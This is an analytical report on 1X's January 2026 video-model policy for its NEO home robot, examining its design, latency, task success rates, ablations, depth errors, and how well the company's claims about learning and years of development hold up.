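Many egocentric recordings come with only a short description of the task. 1X used a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to write longer ones. For example, a clip labelled "wash plate" might get a caption saying that the left hand holds the plate while the right hand moves a sponge in circles. 1X says the longer captions should help because they resemble those the original video model was trained on and make it clearer which movement the words refer to.

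1X then had to choose between saved versions of the video model. A version that makes attractive videos might still place the hand slightly wrong, so 1X compared movements. It took recordings of the robot, had each version generate a video from the starting image, and ran the IDM on the result. It then measured how far the estimated movements were from the recorded ones with a method called dynamic time warping:

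*D*(*A*, *B*) = min Σ ‖*aᵢ* − *bⱼ*‖.

*A* is the recorded series of movements and *B* is the estimated one. The method pairs moments from the two series in order, choosing the pairing with the smallest total difference. Suppose the real NEO reaches a cup in two seconds and the generated NEO takes three. At two seconds, the generated hand is still a third of the way short, which would count as an error in a second-by-second comparison. Dynamic time warping matches the two arrivals, so the slower pace adds little to the total difference.

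This measure still penalises a hand that reaches the same cup by a different route, an objection 1X had raised in 2025 to grading policies against an expert's movements. The measure also needs a recording of the task, so if 1X's test recordings resembled its 70 hours of training data, 1X chose the version that was best at picking things up, which may not be the best at ironing.

### From a request to a movement

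If an owner asks NEO to open a sliding door in front of it, 1X's software sends the request as text to a server. The video model there uses the text and the current camera image to generate a five-second video of NEO sliding the door open.

The IDM then processes two frames of the video at a time, eight frames apart, which is half a second if the video has 16 frames a second. It passes both frames through Depth Anything, an existing model that estimates how far away each part of a picture is. This helps because a hand moving straight away from the camera hardly changes position in the image, even though its distance changes a lot. A second network then turns the results into movements using flow matching, a technique that starts from random numbers and gradually transforms them into a plausible answer.

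The IDM starts from random numbers, so it gives a slightly different answer each time. The pairs of frames also overlap, so several of them cover the same moment. 1X averages these estimates to keep the arm from jerking. If the errors were independent, averaging 16 estimates would cut the typical error to a quarter. But averaging can't remove an error that all the estimates share. If the video shows the door handle in the wrong place, every estimate will send the hand there.

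Multiplying the probabilities shows what this division of labour assumes. Ye and colleagues write the job of a video-based policy as

*p*(video, movements | past images, instruction) = *p*(video | past images, instruction) × *p*(movements | video),

leaving out the robot's joint positions, which DreamZero also receives. The first factor is a video model and the second is an IDM. Splitting the job in this way loses nothing in principle. In practice, each of two separately trained models makes its own errors, and the video model gets no signal during training when it draws something the IDM can't convert accurately. Ye and colleagues instead trained one network to produce video and movements together, which they believe keeps the two in closer agreement.

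As a partial remedy, 1X says it uses "the IDM's metrics and rejection sampling" to discard videos in which NEO moves in impossible ways, although its main robot tests used the first video generated. *EVA* (2026) describes a system with the same two parts that goes further by using the IDM's output as feedback to train the video model.

### Twelve seconds of waiting for five seconds of movement

The video model takes 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video, and the IDM takes another second, so NEO waits 12 seconds before it begins to move, not counting any delay in sending data. These times are for a server setup that 1X built with the company Verda, in which several graphics chips work together.

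A task that needs 30 seconds of movement would take six rounds. If NEO stopped after each one and took a new picture, the whole task would last

6 × (12 + 5) = 102 seconds,

and NEO would stand still for 72 of them. The server could save time by generating the next video while NEO was still moving. It would then have to start from the last generated frame, because the real one wouldn't exist yet. The task would take about 72 seconds, but any difference between the video and the real room would carry over into the next round.

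Reliability would be a bigger problem than speed. If each round succeeded 90% of the time and one failure ruined the task, NEO would complete all six rounds 53% of the time. At 70% per round, it would finish about 12% of the time. In practice, a robot could sometimes recover from a mistake, but it would have to notice the mistake first.

The January system is open-loop, like UniPi. NEO follows each plan for five seconds regardless of what its camera shows, so the system has little chance to detect something going wrong. 1X acknowledges that longer tasks will need closed-loop planning and some memory of what the robot has already done.

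Large video models can run faster than this. Ye and colleagues made DreamZero 38 times faster and ran it in a closed loop, producing new movements about seven times a second. After each short series of movements, they replaced the predicted frames in the model's memory with real ones from the camera, so prediction errors didn't build up. DreamZero has the same number of parameters as 1X's model, though the hardware may differ.

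Another option is to skip generating video while the robot is working. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) cites Fast-WAM, a policy that benefits from learning to predict video during training, even though it doesn't generate any when it controls a robot. If that works as well for unfamiliar household tasks, the 11 seconds are unnecessary. But NEO's owner would lose the chance to have a person or a program inspect the video before the robot acts on it.

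### Eight tasks, 30 attempts each

1X published many pairs of clips showing a generated video beside what NEO then did. They include new kinds of movement, two-handed tasks and interactions with people, and 1X says the two versions "generally align well". The company chose the clips, so the tests in which it counted results are better evidence.

Those tests covered steaming a shirt, grabbing a bag of chips, opening a sliding door, ironing a shirt, using a watering can, scrubbing a dish, drawing a smiley face and pouring cereal. 1X shows the success rates in a bar chart, with drawing and pouring at zero. In the accompanying text, 1X doesn't give percentages for the other six and describes the results only as "stable success rates across diverse action primitives", meaning basic types of movement.

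The chart also marks one standard error on either side of each result. A task that succeeded in half of its 30 attempts has a standard error of about nine percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 18 points either way, so its true success rate could easily be 35% or 65%. The results are precise enough to separate tasks that usually work from tasks that rarely do, but not to rank tasks with similar scores.

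The two zeros are less certain than they look. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every attempt fails, but a robot with a true success rate of 9.5% would fail 30 times in a row in about one of every 20 tests. So NEO may succeed at pouring cereal on rare occasions.

NEO may have failed at pouring cereal and drawing a face because both tasks need constant adjustment by sight and touch, which it can't do while following a fixed plan. When pouring, it has to adjust the tilt of the box and stop at the right time, depending on how fast the cereal comes out. When drawing, it has to keep the pen against the paper with steady pressure. Opening a sliding door is more forgiving because the track guides the door and the hand mostly has to keep pushing sideways. 1X says that faster generation would help with contact-heavy tasks, but it doesn't explain these two failures individually.

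1X doesn't define success for each task either, which matters most for ironing. Each attempt used a single five-second generated video, too short to iron a whole shirt, so a successful attempt was probably a stroke or two of the iron across the cloth. That is still impressive for a robot whose own recordings were almost all of picking things up and putting them down, but an owner would have to ask for many such strokes to iron a whole shirt.

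The eight tasks include ironing and the sliding door, two of the four tasks that 1X's press release listed as new. 1X gives no success rate for the other two, operating a toilet seat and brushing a person's hair.

### What human video and long captions added

1X ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to measure their effect. The company compared three versions of the video model. One had the full training, one lacked the human video, and one lacked both the human video and the long captions.

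1X first had people judge the generated videos. It used three sets of 500 starting images with prompts:

- Familiar tasks: mostly picking up and placing objects, but with clutter and awkward positions.
- New tasks: for example, whisking in a bowl, pulling out a tissue, picking the bigger of two objects, or using both hands.
- Invented scenes: picking up unfamiliar household objects in pictures made by an image generator.

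The judges accepted a video if it was physically plausible, completed the task and showed something NEO could do. Long captions raised the acceptance rate on all three sets. Human video raised it on the new tasks and the invented scenes, but made no difference or slightly lowered it on the familiar tasks. 1X suggests that good robot recordings already covered the familiar tasks and that the human video diluted those recordings.

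These results are the most precise in the post because each set has 500 videos, which keeps the standard error to at most 2.2 points, about a quarter of the error for 30 robot attempts. But they are based on people's judgments of the videos, and a judge can't always tell whether NEO's real hand would reach the object.

1X then ran each of the three versions on the robot 30 times per task on six tasks, leaving out drawing and pouring. The three versions did about equally well at grabbing chips, the only one of the six tasks that 1X counts as familiar. This result is imprecise, because 30 attempts each can reliably separate two versions with true success rates near 50% only if those rates differ by about 25 percentage points or more.

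Scrubbing a dish was the hardest task. Only the full version succeeded. 1X says the other two misinterpreted the instruction, meaning that their videos showed NEO doing the wrong thing. Improving NEO's arm or the IDM could not have fixed that. 1X describes the full version's success rate in the text only as "nonzero". The full version would need at least six successes, against zero in 30, for the difference to pass the usual 5% significance test.

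1X ran the tests on the same robot in the same setting, but wrote that it did "not control further with blind evaluation or checkpoint selection". The person running the tests could therefore have known which version was in use. If they expected the full version to do better, they might have laid out the shirt more carefully for it, or counted a doubtful stroke of the iron as a success. This weakens the tests, and 1X knew how to prevent it, since its 2025 tests on EVE had been double-blind.

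1X also did not control for the choice of checkpoint. A model's performance on the robot can vary between saved versions from the same training run, so part of any difference could come from which version 1X used.

Independent evidence supports the value of human video. When Ye and colleagues gave DreamZero only 12 minutes of video of people doing tasks that were new to the robot, with no record of their movements, its performance on those tasks improved by more than 42% in relative terms. They used an AgiBot robot, not NEO, and the videos showed the same tasks they later tested. 1X doesn't say whether anyone irons a shirt or opens a sliding door in its 900 hours of human video. If somebody does, NEO learned those tasks much more directly from that video than from the web video.

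None of 1X's three versions left out the web video, so the tests can't show how much it contributed. Removing pretraining altogether would not be very informative, because a model trained from scratch on 970 hours would almost certainly generate poor videos. Comparing two starting models, one trained on much less web video than the other, would be more useful. Ye and colleagues made a related comparison and found that larger pretrained video models made better predictions, and that better predictions led to better movements.

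1X also sees a connection between video quality and success on the robot. The contest results gave reason to doubt such connections, because Wang and colleagues found that a higher PSNR didn't improve planning. Human judges are a better guide than PSNR here, since they reject a video in which NEO scrubs the table instead of the dish, even if the image is sharp.

### Choosing the best of eight videos

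If bad videos cause failures, choosing the best of several should help NEO succeed more often. 1X tested this by having NEO pull a tissue from a box. With one generated video per attempt, NEO succeeded 30% of the time. When the system generated eight videos and NEO followed the best one, it succeeded 45% of the time.

1X doesn't give the number of attempts. It can't have been the usual 30, because 45% of 30 is 13.5. The smallest number that gives both percentages exactly is 20, with six successes in one condition and nine in the other. The standard error of the difference would then be

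√(0.30 × 0.70/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 points, which is the same size as the improvement. Luck alone would often produce a gap like that. To be reasonably confident that the improvement was real, 1X would have needed about 80 attempts in each condition.

Even if the improvement is real, it is surprisingly small. Suppose each video independently had a 30% chance of working, and somebody could always recognise one that would work. The chance that at least one of the eight would work is

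1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94.

NEO should then have succeeded 94% of the time. At least one of the two assumptions must be badly wrong.

The eight videos may not be independent. They all start from the same camera image, so if the model misjudges how far away the tissue is, it may make the same mistake in all eight. If, for example, no video would work in 55% of attempts and each video had a two-thirds chance in the rest, a single video would succeed 30% of the time and always picking the best of eight would succeed 45% of the time, just as 1X found.

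The other possibility is that people can spot obviously wrong videos but can't tell which of the rest will work. 1X says that the model occasionally showed NEO picking up the whole box instead of pulling out a tissue, and that attempts based on such bad videos almost never succeed. If a third of the videos were obviously wrong and always led to failure, and the rest succeeded 45% of the time, a randomly chosen video would succeed 30% of the time. Discarding the obviously wrong ones would raise that to 45%. Both explanations fit the numbers, and both may be partly true.

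If people can't see the errors, a better judge would help. 1X suggests using a vision-language model to choose automatically, but that model would be judging the same convincing videos. A judge that considered the movements, like 1X's existing 2025 evaluator, might do better. If all eight videos share the same error, however, no judge can find a good one, and the video model has to improve.

### Why the hand misses when the video succeeds

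Depth errors are the hardest to see, and they make NEO's hand stop short of an object or go past it. 1X attributes them to monocular pretraining, meaning the model learned from single-camera video.

A single image doesn't determine how far away an object is. An object's width in a picture is proportional to its real width divided by its distance. A tissue box 12 centimetres wide and 40 centimetres away looks as wide as one that is 15 centimetres wide and 50 centimetres away, because 12/40 and 15/50 are both 0.3. People also judge distance from shadows, familiar sizes and the slightly different view from each eye. A video model can learn some of these clues, but it is trained only to produce pictures that look right, and a picture of either box would look right.

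Suppose the real tissue is 50 centimetres from the camera, but the model generates a hand about 11% too large, the size it would appear at 45 centimetres. In the video, the fingers meet the tissue and it comes out of the box with the hand, so a viewer assumes they are touching. The IDM correctly estimates that the generated hand stops at 45 centimetres, so NEO's real fingers close five centimetres in front of the tissue.

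Anybody watching would notice a hand five centimetres too far to the left, but an error in depth is harder to see. A judge who picks the best of eight videos can therefore remove most sideways errors but few depth errors, which may be why the selection helped so little. The IDM's depth model can't correct depth errors either, because it measures depth in the generated picture, which already contains them.

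This is also a form of the optimism that 1X found in its 2025 evaluator. 1X says that fine-tuning on NEO's recordings greatly reduced such errors in the video policy, but gives no figure. Other researchers see similar problems in video world models generally. *Demonstration Synthesis from a Single Scan via Gaussian Splatting* (2026) says that these models invent things that aren't there and generate frames whose timing doesn't match feasible movements. It proposes building training scenes from a 3D scan instead.

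1X proposes adding depth measurements or stereo, which uses two cameras side by side. If the cameras are six centimetres apart, an object 45 centimetres away shifts more between the two images than one 50 centimetres away, so the robot could tell the two distances apart. Closed-loop control would also help, because a robot that checked its camera as its fingers neared the tissue could see that they hadn't touched it and reach a little further.

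## Can NEO learn a new task from video on demand?

With the January 2026 system, NEO can't watch a video of a chore and then copy it, as a 1X spokesperson said the day after the announcement. NEO can attempt a chore that nobody taught it when an owner asks in words. It sometimes succeeds, probably in part because its video model learned from other people's videos beforehand. 1X also expects NEO to improve through its own attempts, but has published no results showing this.

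The announcement made these abilities easy to confuse. 1X headlined its press release "NEO's Starting to Learn On Its Own" and promised that NEO could use a video model to "turn any request into an AI capability on demand".

### Learning from video before anyone asks

The best-supported part of the claim is 1X's statement in the release that the system lets NEO "build on humanity's vast knowledge as captured in video". In its technical post, 1X describes NEO using both hands together and interacting with people, neither of which was in its training dataset, and says this "suggests" that the knowledge came from web video and first-person human video. The evidence is only suggestive because none of 1X's tests separated the contribution of the web video from the rest.

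NVIDIA's DreamZero supports the general idea of building robot policies on video models. Ye and colleagues report that it did more than twice as well as leading vision-language-action models on actions and motions it had not trained on. But DreamZero is a different system on different robots, so this result doesn't show how often NEO succeeds.

NEO benefits from new internet videos only after somebody has trained its model on them, although Børnich's phrase "can now learn from internet-scale video" could also suggest that NEO itself keeps learning from the internet. If a new kind of tin opener becomes popular next year, videos of people using it won't help NEO until somebody trains the model on them.

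### Attempting an untrained task

Both Børnich and Ho said that NEO could turn "any prompt" into action. This is nearly always true in the literal sense that the video model will generate something for almost any text and the IDM will convert it into movements, but those movements may not accomplish the task. When 1X asked NEO to pour cereal, it moved but never succeeded. 1X worded its research page more carefully, inviting people to ask NEO anything and "watch it attempt the task entirely autonomously".

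Owners will care more about how often the attempts work. 1X's main tests included one task familiar to NEO, grabbing a bag of chips, and seven unfamiliar ones. NEO succeeded at least once on five of the seven. This result is meaningful because a policy that NVIDIA's DreamGen team trained for another humanoid, using only pick-and-place recordings, scored zero at ironing. NEO managed some ironing with robot data that was nearly as narrow.

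Succeeding at five of seven tasks falls far short of showing that NEO can respond successfully to "any prompt". 1X chose the tasks and may have picked ones it expected to work. Even if it had drawn them at random from everything owners might ask for, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 29% to 96%, counting a request as a success if NEO managed it once in 30 attempts.

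In 1X's tissue test, NEO failed 55% of the time even when it followed the best of eight generated videos. At least for that task, this contradicts the claim in 1X's technical post that "what the model can visualize, NEO usually can do".

1X tested attempts based on five seconds of generated video, but owners think of a task as a whole chore. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, listed what doing the laundry involves: emptying pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away. When he wrote, two months before the new system came out, he had never seen a humanoid complete a household chore from start to finish.

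1X's promise in the press release that the model keeps its "composure amid rapid environmental shifts" conflicts with how the system works. NEO plans and moves for 17 seconds without checking its camera again, so if a child moves the shirt during that time, NEO will iron the place where the shirt used to be. The model may well cope with unusual lighting or a cluttered table, since these are visible in the first image, but it can't respond to later changes.

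### Copying a clip

On 13 January 2026, TechCrunch challenged 1X's claim, and a company spokesperson clarified that its current robots do not immediately learn a new task from video they have captured. So an owner can't load the dishwasher in front of NEO and expect it to do the job the next evening.

The clarification fits the published design, in which the video model computes *p*(*Z* | *z₀*, *c*) from a starting frame and text. To follow a demonstration, it would have to compute

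*p*(*Z* | *z₀*, *c*, *V*),

where *V* is the owner's clip. The published system has no input for *V*. An owner could describe the clip in words, but if the point of the clip is to show how a particular pushchair folds, a sentence may not be enough.

1X never explicitly promised this ability, but the idea spread. Eleven days after the clarification, The Robot Report ran its headline about learning by watching, though the article mentions only voice and text prompts.

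Robots can learn a particular task from video more slowly, by training on it. DreamZero did so with human video, and Ye and colleagues got a similar benefit from 20 minutes of video of other robots. 1X could presumably do the same with clips from owners. This wouldn't be learning on demand, because somebody would have to retrain the model and check that it hadn't become worse at other tasks.

Other researchers are working on the faster way. *Zero-WAM* (2026) is subtitled "In-Context World-Action Modeling from Human Videos for Open-Ended Task Generalization". In-context learning means that a model uses an example supplied with the request, without changing its parameters, much as a chatbot can imitate a letter that a user pastes in. *Zero-WAM* also cites WAM-TTT, whose title describes steering a robot model by "watching human play at test time". 1X may add something similar, but its January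 system doesn't work this way.

### Improving through its own attempts

1X was least consistent about self-improvement. In the press release, Børnich called the system a "starting point" for NEO's ability to teach itself, but 1X also wrote, in the present tense, that the model "enables NEO to collect its own data and master new capabilities autonomously". The Robot Report added the word "eventually" when it paraphrased the release's next sentence. In the technical post, 1X described a "flywheel", in which NEO's experience improves the model and the better model gives NEO more useful experience. But 1X ended the post by looking forward to "a future where NEO can teach itself".

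1X makes a good argument for the flywheel when it says that "nonzero success across a broad set of tasks" is enough to begin. Suppose the company wants 100 recordings of NEO doing a task successfully, to use as training examples. If NEO succeeds with probability *p*, it needs about 100/*p* attempts. At the 30% success rate of the tissue test, that is about 333 attempts, or an hour and a half at 17 seconds each, plus the time to reset the scene. At 1%, it is 10,000 attempts and about 47 hours, which is tedious but possible with several robots. At zero, no number of attempts would produce an example, so getting from zero to 1% matters far more than it would appear to on a bar chart.

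Recordings of failed attempts are useful too. One in which NEO's hand closes in front of the tissue box gives the video model an example of the kind of depth error it tends to make, and the IDM can learn from any movement.

But someone or something has to recognise the successes. Suppose NEO succeeds in 5% of 1,000 attempts, and an automatic judge is right 70% of the time, the accuracy 1X used as an example for its 2025 evaluator. The judge would accept 35 of the 50 successes and 285 of the 950 failures. Only 11% of the accepted recordings would be successes, so a policy trained to copy them would mostly copy failures. A real judge could do much better, because judging a finished attempt is easier than predicting one. But for 90% of the accepted recordings to be successes, it could wrongly accept only about one failure in 170, even if it recognised every success. People could do the judging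 instead, but then the robot would depend on human labour again.

NEO's successes may also be unrepresentative. If it can pull out a tissue only when the box is at a convenient distance, all its successful examples will come from that distance. For these reasons, 1X's statement that "NEO can only improve from here" is too strong. Training a robot on its own experience can make it perform worse, and 1X has not published success rates from before and after such training.

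1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, comes closest to reporting that the process has begun. 1X said robots at its factory in Hayward, California, were collecting data and using the 1X World Model to learn practical tasks, such as stocking parts for the assembly staff. The company didn't say how often the robots succeeded, how much they had improved or how much help they had from remote operators.

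### The World Model Lab

On 4 June 2026, 1X announced a World Model Lab led by Sam Sinha, who had worked on image and video generation at Luma AI. In the announcement, 1X said that NEO could now carry out completely unseen tasks without examples, but gave no new test results.

The lab's thesis that robotics is not a fine-tuning problem departs from the January recipe, which relied on fine-tuning. In January, 1X presented relying on a general video model as an advantage, because NEO would benefit whenever video models improved. In June, Sinha complained that robotics had treated data from physical bodies as "a second-class citizen".

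The new plan also returns to data collected by human operators, which 1X's January press release described as a bottleneck that the company's world model would help NEO escape. The lab's list of training data includes recordings from remotely operated robots. After pretraining, 1X plans to deploy robots, collect more data and use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a score. Self-improvement is a later step in this plan, as it was in January.

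The January results still show that NEO could iron and open a door without robot examples of either task. But the change of plan suggests that 1X no longer thinks lightly adapting a general video model is the quickest way to a dependable robot. The depth errors it found could explain this, since a small amount of robot data at the end of training may not be enough to correct them, though 1X doesn't give this as its reason.

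### Waiting for NEO

Nine days after the January launch, Eric Jang announced that he was leaving 1X. He cited the new world model as one of several projects that "really show a realistic path towards the product working". This is praise from someone who knew the system well, but it also implies that the product was not yet fully working.

Since then, NEO's hardware has advanced faster than the published evidence of its autonomy. In its April post, 1X wrote that customers had ordered 10,000 NEOs in five days, a full year's production, and that the factory was now running. The post also described NEO's pair of stereo cameras, so the robot already has the equipment for one of the depth fixes 1X proposed in January. By July, 1X had shown new hands with touch sensors and force control, which could help with pouring and drawing if the software learns to use them. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots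 can already walk*, called the hardware impressive but said NEO still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

1X has not made clear which AI system the first customers will get. Its research page calls the world model NEO's "cognitive core", but the same page says Redwood is the model "that we will be deploying to homes". Redwood is small enough to run on the robot, while the January video policy needed several graphics chips in a server. 1X may use both, perhaps with Redwood for familiar chores and the video policy for unusual requests, but it has not explained how it would divide the work.

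Customers can't yet test for themselves whether NEO can learn a new task from video on demand. 1X said in April that it was giving priority to its own staff, who would test the robots at home. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that the first private deliveries were due by the end of the year. On 3 November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still called NEO "upcoming".

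No one seems to have independently tested the January system. NEO did nothing autonomously in the Wall Street Journal's test, but that test took place before 1X announced the system, so it can't show whether the system works in an ordinary home.

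## What carried over from the earlier models, and does "years of developing" hold up?

By January 2026, 1X had been working on world models for about two years, so Børnich's phrase "years of developing our World Model" is roughly accurate for the research as a whole. It is much less accurate for the system he was announcing, which takes different inputs from the earlier ones and does a different job. 1X had probably been working on that system's method for less than a year.

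| | 2024 simulator | 2025 evaluator | 2026 video policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Simulate the robot so that engineers can test policies | Predict which policy will do better | Control the robot |
| Robot | EVE | EVE and NEO | NEO |
| What steers the prediction | Exact movements | Exact movements | A written instruction |
| Pretraining | Undisclosed | Web video | Web video, then 900 hours of egocentric human video |
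| Robot data | Thousands of hours | Teleoperated and autonomous attempts, total undisclosed | 70 hours for the video model, 400 for the IDM |
| Output | Video | Four seconds of video and a value | Five seconds of video, then movements |
| Published tests | Selected clips | Predictions compared with real results, including double-blind tests on EVE | 30 attempts per task on NEO, not blind, and people's ratings of videos |

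The 2025 evaluator looks like a direct successor to the 2024 simulator. Both predict the results of given movements, and 1X demonstrated them in the same way, including with an imaginary guitar. The big change came between June 2025 and January 2026, when movements became the system's output instead of the model's input.

### What the 2025 and 2026 systems share

1X says that both later systems learned from web video before they learned from robots. It hasn't named the video model behind either one, so they may have had different starting points. In the 2025 report, 1X wrote "we pre-train on web-scale video data", which could mean that it did this training itself. But when 1X opened its World Model Lab a year later, Børnich said the reason was that it needed to pretrain its own video models. That would be an odd reason if 1X had already been doing so at scale, so it more likely adapted someone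 else's model both times.

The January model has 14 billion parameters, but its size doesn't identify it. Both NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 and Wan, the family of open models that Revontuli and the DreamGen team used, come in a version that size.

1X also checked both systems' predictions against reality rather than relying on how convincing the videos looked. In 2025, it compared predicted success rates with a real robot's scores. In January 2026, it compared the movements in generated videos with recorded ones, then had NEO carry out the generated plans.

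Some of what 1X learned in 2025 was of little use for the video policy. The evaluator needed recordings of failures, because without them it predicted too many successes. The video policy has to generate a success every time, and 1X fine-tuned it mainly on "high quality pick-and-place data". The January design also doesn't include the evaluator's value estimate.

### Did weights, recordings or code pass from one to the next?

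1X doesn't say whether the January video policy reused weights from the 2025 evaluator. That seems unlikely, because the evaluator is not among the training stages 1X lists, though the list may be incomplete.

1X wouldn't have needed the old weights anyway. For the contest, Mereu and colleagues turned a text-steered video model into a movement-steered one by adding fairly few parameters. They also kept the layers that process text so later work could use written prompts. 1X could have adapted the same general model in a similar way to make both of its systems as separate branches.

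Recordings are more likely to have carried over, though probably not those from EVE, whose joints differ from NEO's. 1X had already tried robot play as training data for the evaluator, and it trained the January IDM partly on random play, so the two could share some recordings.

The company may also have reused its data-handling software. In his March 2024 essay, Jang (2024) wrote that he spent "an unreasonable amount" of time on logging and on programs that feed data to models. One task was putting everything a robot records in chronological order. All three systems need video matched to movements, so this work would have been useful whichever model 1X trained, though it would not show up in a technical post.

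### How new were the new parts?

Text steering, a training stage on egocentric human video and the IDM all appear for the first time in 1X's account of the January system. The first two had some precedent at 1X.

By March 2025, 1X was advertising for a research engineer to build generative models of "video, audio, text, actions" that would predict all of NEO's future sensor readings and actions from its past ones. So 1X was already interested in models that handle text and produce movements while it was developing the evaluator. But the advertisement only shows what 1X hoped to build, and 1X didn't publish a model like this in 2025.

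1X had also tried human video earlier, for the evaluator, but it helped less than recordings of 1X's own policies. For the video policy, human video became a full training stage because people can demonstrate tasks that NEO has never done.

The IDM has no such precedent in 1X's publications.

### The people

Eric Jang connects all three systems. According to his website, he was 1X's vice president of AI from 2022 to 2026 and built a team that works on world models, among other things. He co-wrote the 2024 post and still led AI at the company when it announced the January system.

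Daniel Ho is the only other person whom 1X publicly connects with both later systems. He helped announce the contest's sampling stage in November 2024, is one of four named contributors to the 2025 report, and spoke for the new system in the January press release. To explain how the evaluator turns success labels into values, the 2025 report cites a 2023 paper on predicting robot failures that Ho wrote with Cem Gokmen and Mohi Khansari. That step is the part of the evaluator missing from the January design, so his connection to both systems is evidence of continuity in staff more than in method.

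Jack Monas wrote the 2024 post with Jang and contributed to the 2025 report. He also ran much of the contest and maintained its data page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. He may well have worked on the January system too, but 1X credits the post about it only to its "AI Team".

The other two contributors in 2025 were Juntao Ren and Christina Yu. Ren is now a doctoral student at Stanford and writes that he has "spent time at 1X Technologies working on World Models". 1X doesn't name either of them in connection with the January system.

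The earlier team may still have been at 1X in January, despite the lack of names. According to 1X's slides from June 2025, the whole AI team had 34 people. In a group that small, whoever built the video policy could easily have asked whoever built the evaluator how to train a video model on NEO's recordings.

### Jang's two bets

When he left in January 2026, Jang explained how the company came to video models. He thinks progress in applied AI comes from finding and using a few "magical objects", methods that generalise far better than expected. His first was imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy recorded examples. He worked on it at Google from 2018 to 2021, in a project called BC-Z, and found that these models could absorb a surprising amount of data. Jang wrote that the next bet at 1X was video models.

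He doesn't date the second bet, but it had probably begun by March 2024, when he argued in an essay for base models that generate all of a robot's data. It didn't immediately replace the first bet. In the same essay, he was proud that the employees who recorded examples for 1X's robots also trained the skills themselves, which is still imitation learning.

In that essay, Jang also wrote that startups which had trained their own big models from scratch had paid an enormous amount for something others now got free. He expected most successful startups to be those that could "nimbly ride the tide of open-source weights". 1X later came close to this approach with the January system, which was built on a general video model, although 1X doesn't say whether that model was open. The World Model Lab, which 1X opened after Jang left, goes against his advice.

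Jang has also changed his mind about what data robots should learn from. In September 2026, he wrote that he used to think home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperated recordings, collected from customers' homes much as Tesla collects driving data from customers' cars. He now thinks a robot can get its general abilities from other data, such as egocentric video, and needs only a small amount of its own data to learn control.

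1X's own statements changed in a similar way. In its June 2025 post, 1X linked the evaluator's improvement to more computing power and more "real world NEO data". Seven months later, it presented the video policy's main advantage as the ability to handle new tasks without large-scale robot data. 1X pursued video models throughout, but it first expected them to learn mostly from robots and later mostly from people.

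### The contest winners at Verda

The contest is also linked to the January system. 1X thanks "our friends at Verda (Antonio and Aditya)" for help with the server setup. Verda is a European cloud-computing company that was called DataCrunch until 17 November 2025. DataCrunch had supplied the chips for Revontuli's winning contest entries, and four of the nine people who wrote the team's report worked there, including Antonio Dominguez and Aditya Jitta.

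1X gives only first names, but these are almost certainly the same people. Verda's *Inference API for SOTA AI Models* identifies Antonio J. Dominguez as the company's head of AI and lists 1X among its customers and partners. For Jitta, only the first name and employer match, but that is strong enough evidence when both names appear together.

1X thanks the two for making the model run faster, not for designing or training it, so the link doesn't show that 1X used Revontuli's code or the Wan model behind its sampling entry. The two companies may also have known each other before the contest. Still, 1X started the contest to get outside help with world models, and at least two of the winners later helped, though with a different kind of model from the one they built for the contest.

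### How many years?

The length of the work depends on what counts as its beginning.

| Starting point | Time until 12 January 2026 | What it dates |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023: 1X raises money partly to develop NEO | 34 months | The robot's design |
| About September 2023: start of the year of recording behind the 2024 simulator | 28 months | Data collection with EVE |
| March 2024: Jang's talk promises a preview of a world model | 22 months | The first public sign of a model |
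| 18 June 2024: 1X releases the contest's data and code | 19 months | The first public release |
| May 2025: NVIDIA's team publishes DreamGen | 8 months | The IDM design that 1X's resembles |

Counting from the first public release gives just over a year and a half, hardly enough to call "years". But companies usually start work before they publish. In September 2024, 1X wrote that it had gathered the simulator's data "over the last year", which would mean work began around September 2023. That date is probably too early, because 1X also needed recordings of EVE to train ordinary policies and may have collected some of them before anyone planned a world model.

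The March 2024 talk is better evidence. 1X promised an early preview of a world model there, so it must already have had at least a rough version. Even if the company had started only two months before the talk, it would have been working on world models for two years by the time of Børnich's statement.

Børnich also mentioned developing the world model and making NEO's body more human in the same phrase, so "years" may cover both. The work on NEO's body alone had taken almost three years.

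The method is much newer. UniPi came out in 2023, so 1X could have started experimenting with video-based control early on, and NVIDIA says 1X was already using Cosmos Predict in March 2025. But in June 2025, 1X was still presenting its world model as a way to test policies. It probably developed most of the January 2026 system after that, or at least after DreamGen came out.

### One programme or one name?

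The best argument that this was a single continuous programme is that 1X wanted more than a testing tool from the start. In September 2024, it already hoped to train policies inside its simulator, and Jang told VentureBeat that the company was "actively investigating multiple methods for world modeling and video generation". In June 2025, 1X hoped for a model whose generated data would be indistinguishable from real data. It described that data as "the joint distribution over all the sensor readings and actions" of the robot.

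This description does connect the systems mathematically. In the notation used earlier, the joint distribution of future images *Z* and movements *A* splits in two ways:

*p*(*Z*, *A* | *z₀*, *c*) = *p*(*A* | *z₀*, *c*) × *p*(*Z* | *z₀*, *A*, *c*)

*p*(*Z*, *A* | *z₀*, *c*) = *p*(*Z* | *z₀*, *c*) × *p*(*A* | *z₀*, *Z*, *c*)

The first line is a policy followed by a world model, as in 1X's 2025 tests, and the second is a video model followed by an inverse dynamics model (IDM), as in the January system. On this view, 1X spent two years on the same problem and changed the order of the steps.

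But the same equations also describe UniPi, which 1X didn't build. They show that the systems address the same problem, not that one was developed from another. A network trained to predict video from movements also can't simply be run in reverse to infer movements from video.

1X's own technical post supports the view that one name covers successive systems. It introduces the January model without mentioning the 2024 simulator or the 2025 evaluator, and cites only other people's work as predecessors. It doesn't propose using the evaluator to choose the best of several generated videos, though that might have helped. When 1X opened the World Model Lab, it also wrote that the recipe for autonomous humanoids "clicked" with the recent advances, which sounds more like a discovery than the last step of a long-standing plan.

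The second reading fits the January system better, though the first fits the team and its ambitions. 1X kept working on robot video prediction under the same head of AI, and probably reused much of its experience and some of its data. But "years of developing our World Model" will probably make readers imagine one model that improved until it could control NEO, and 1X has published no evidence of this.
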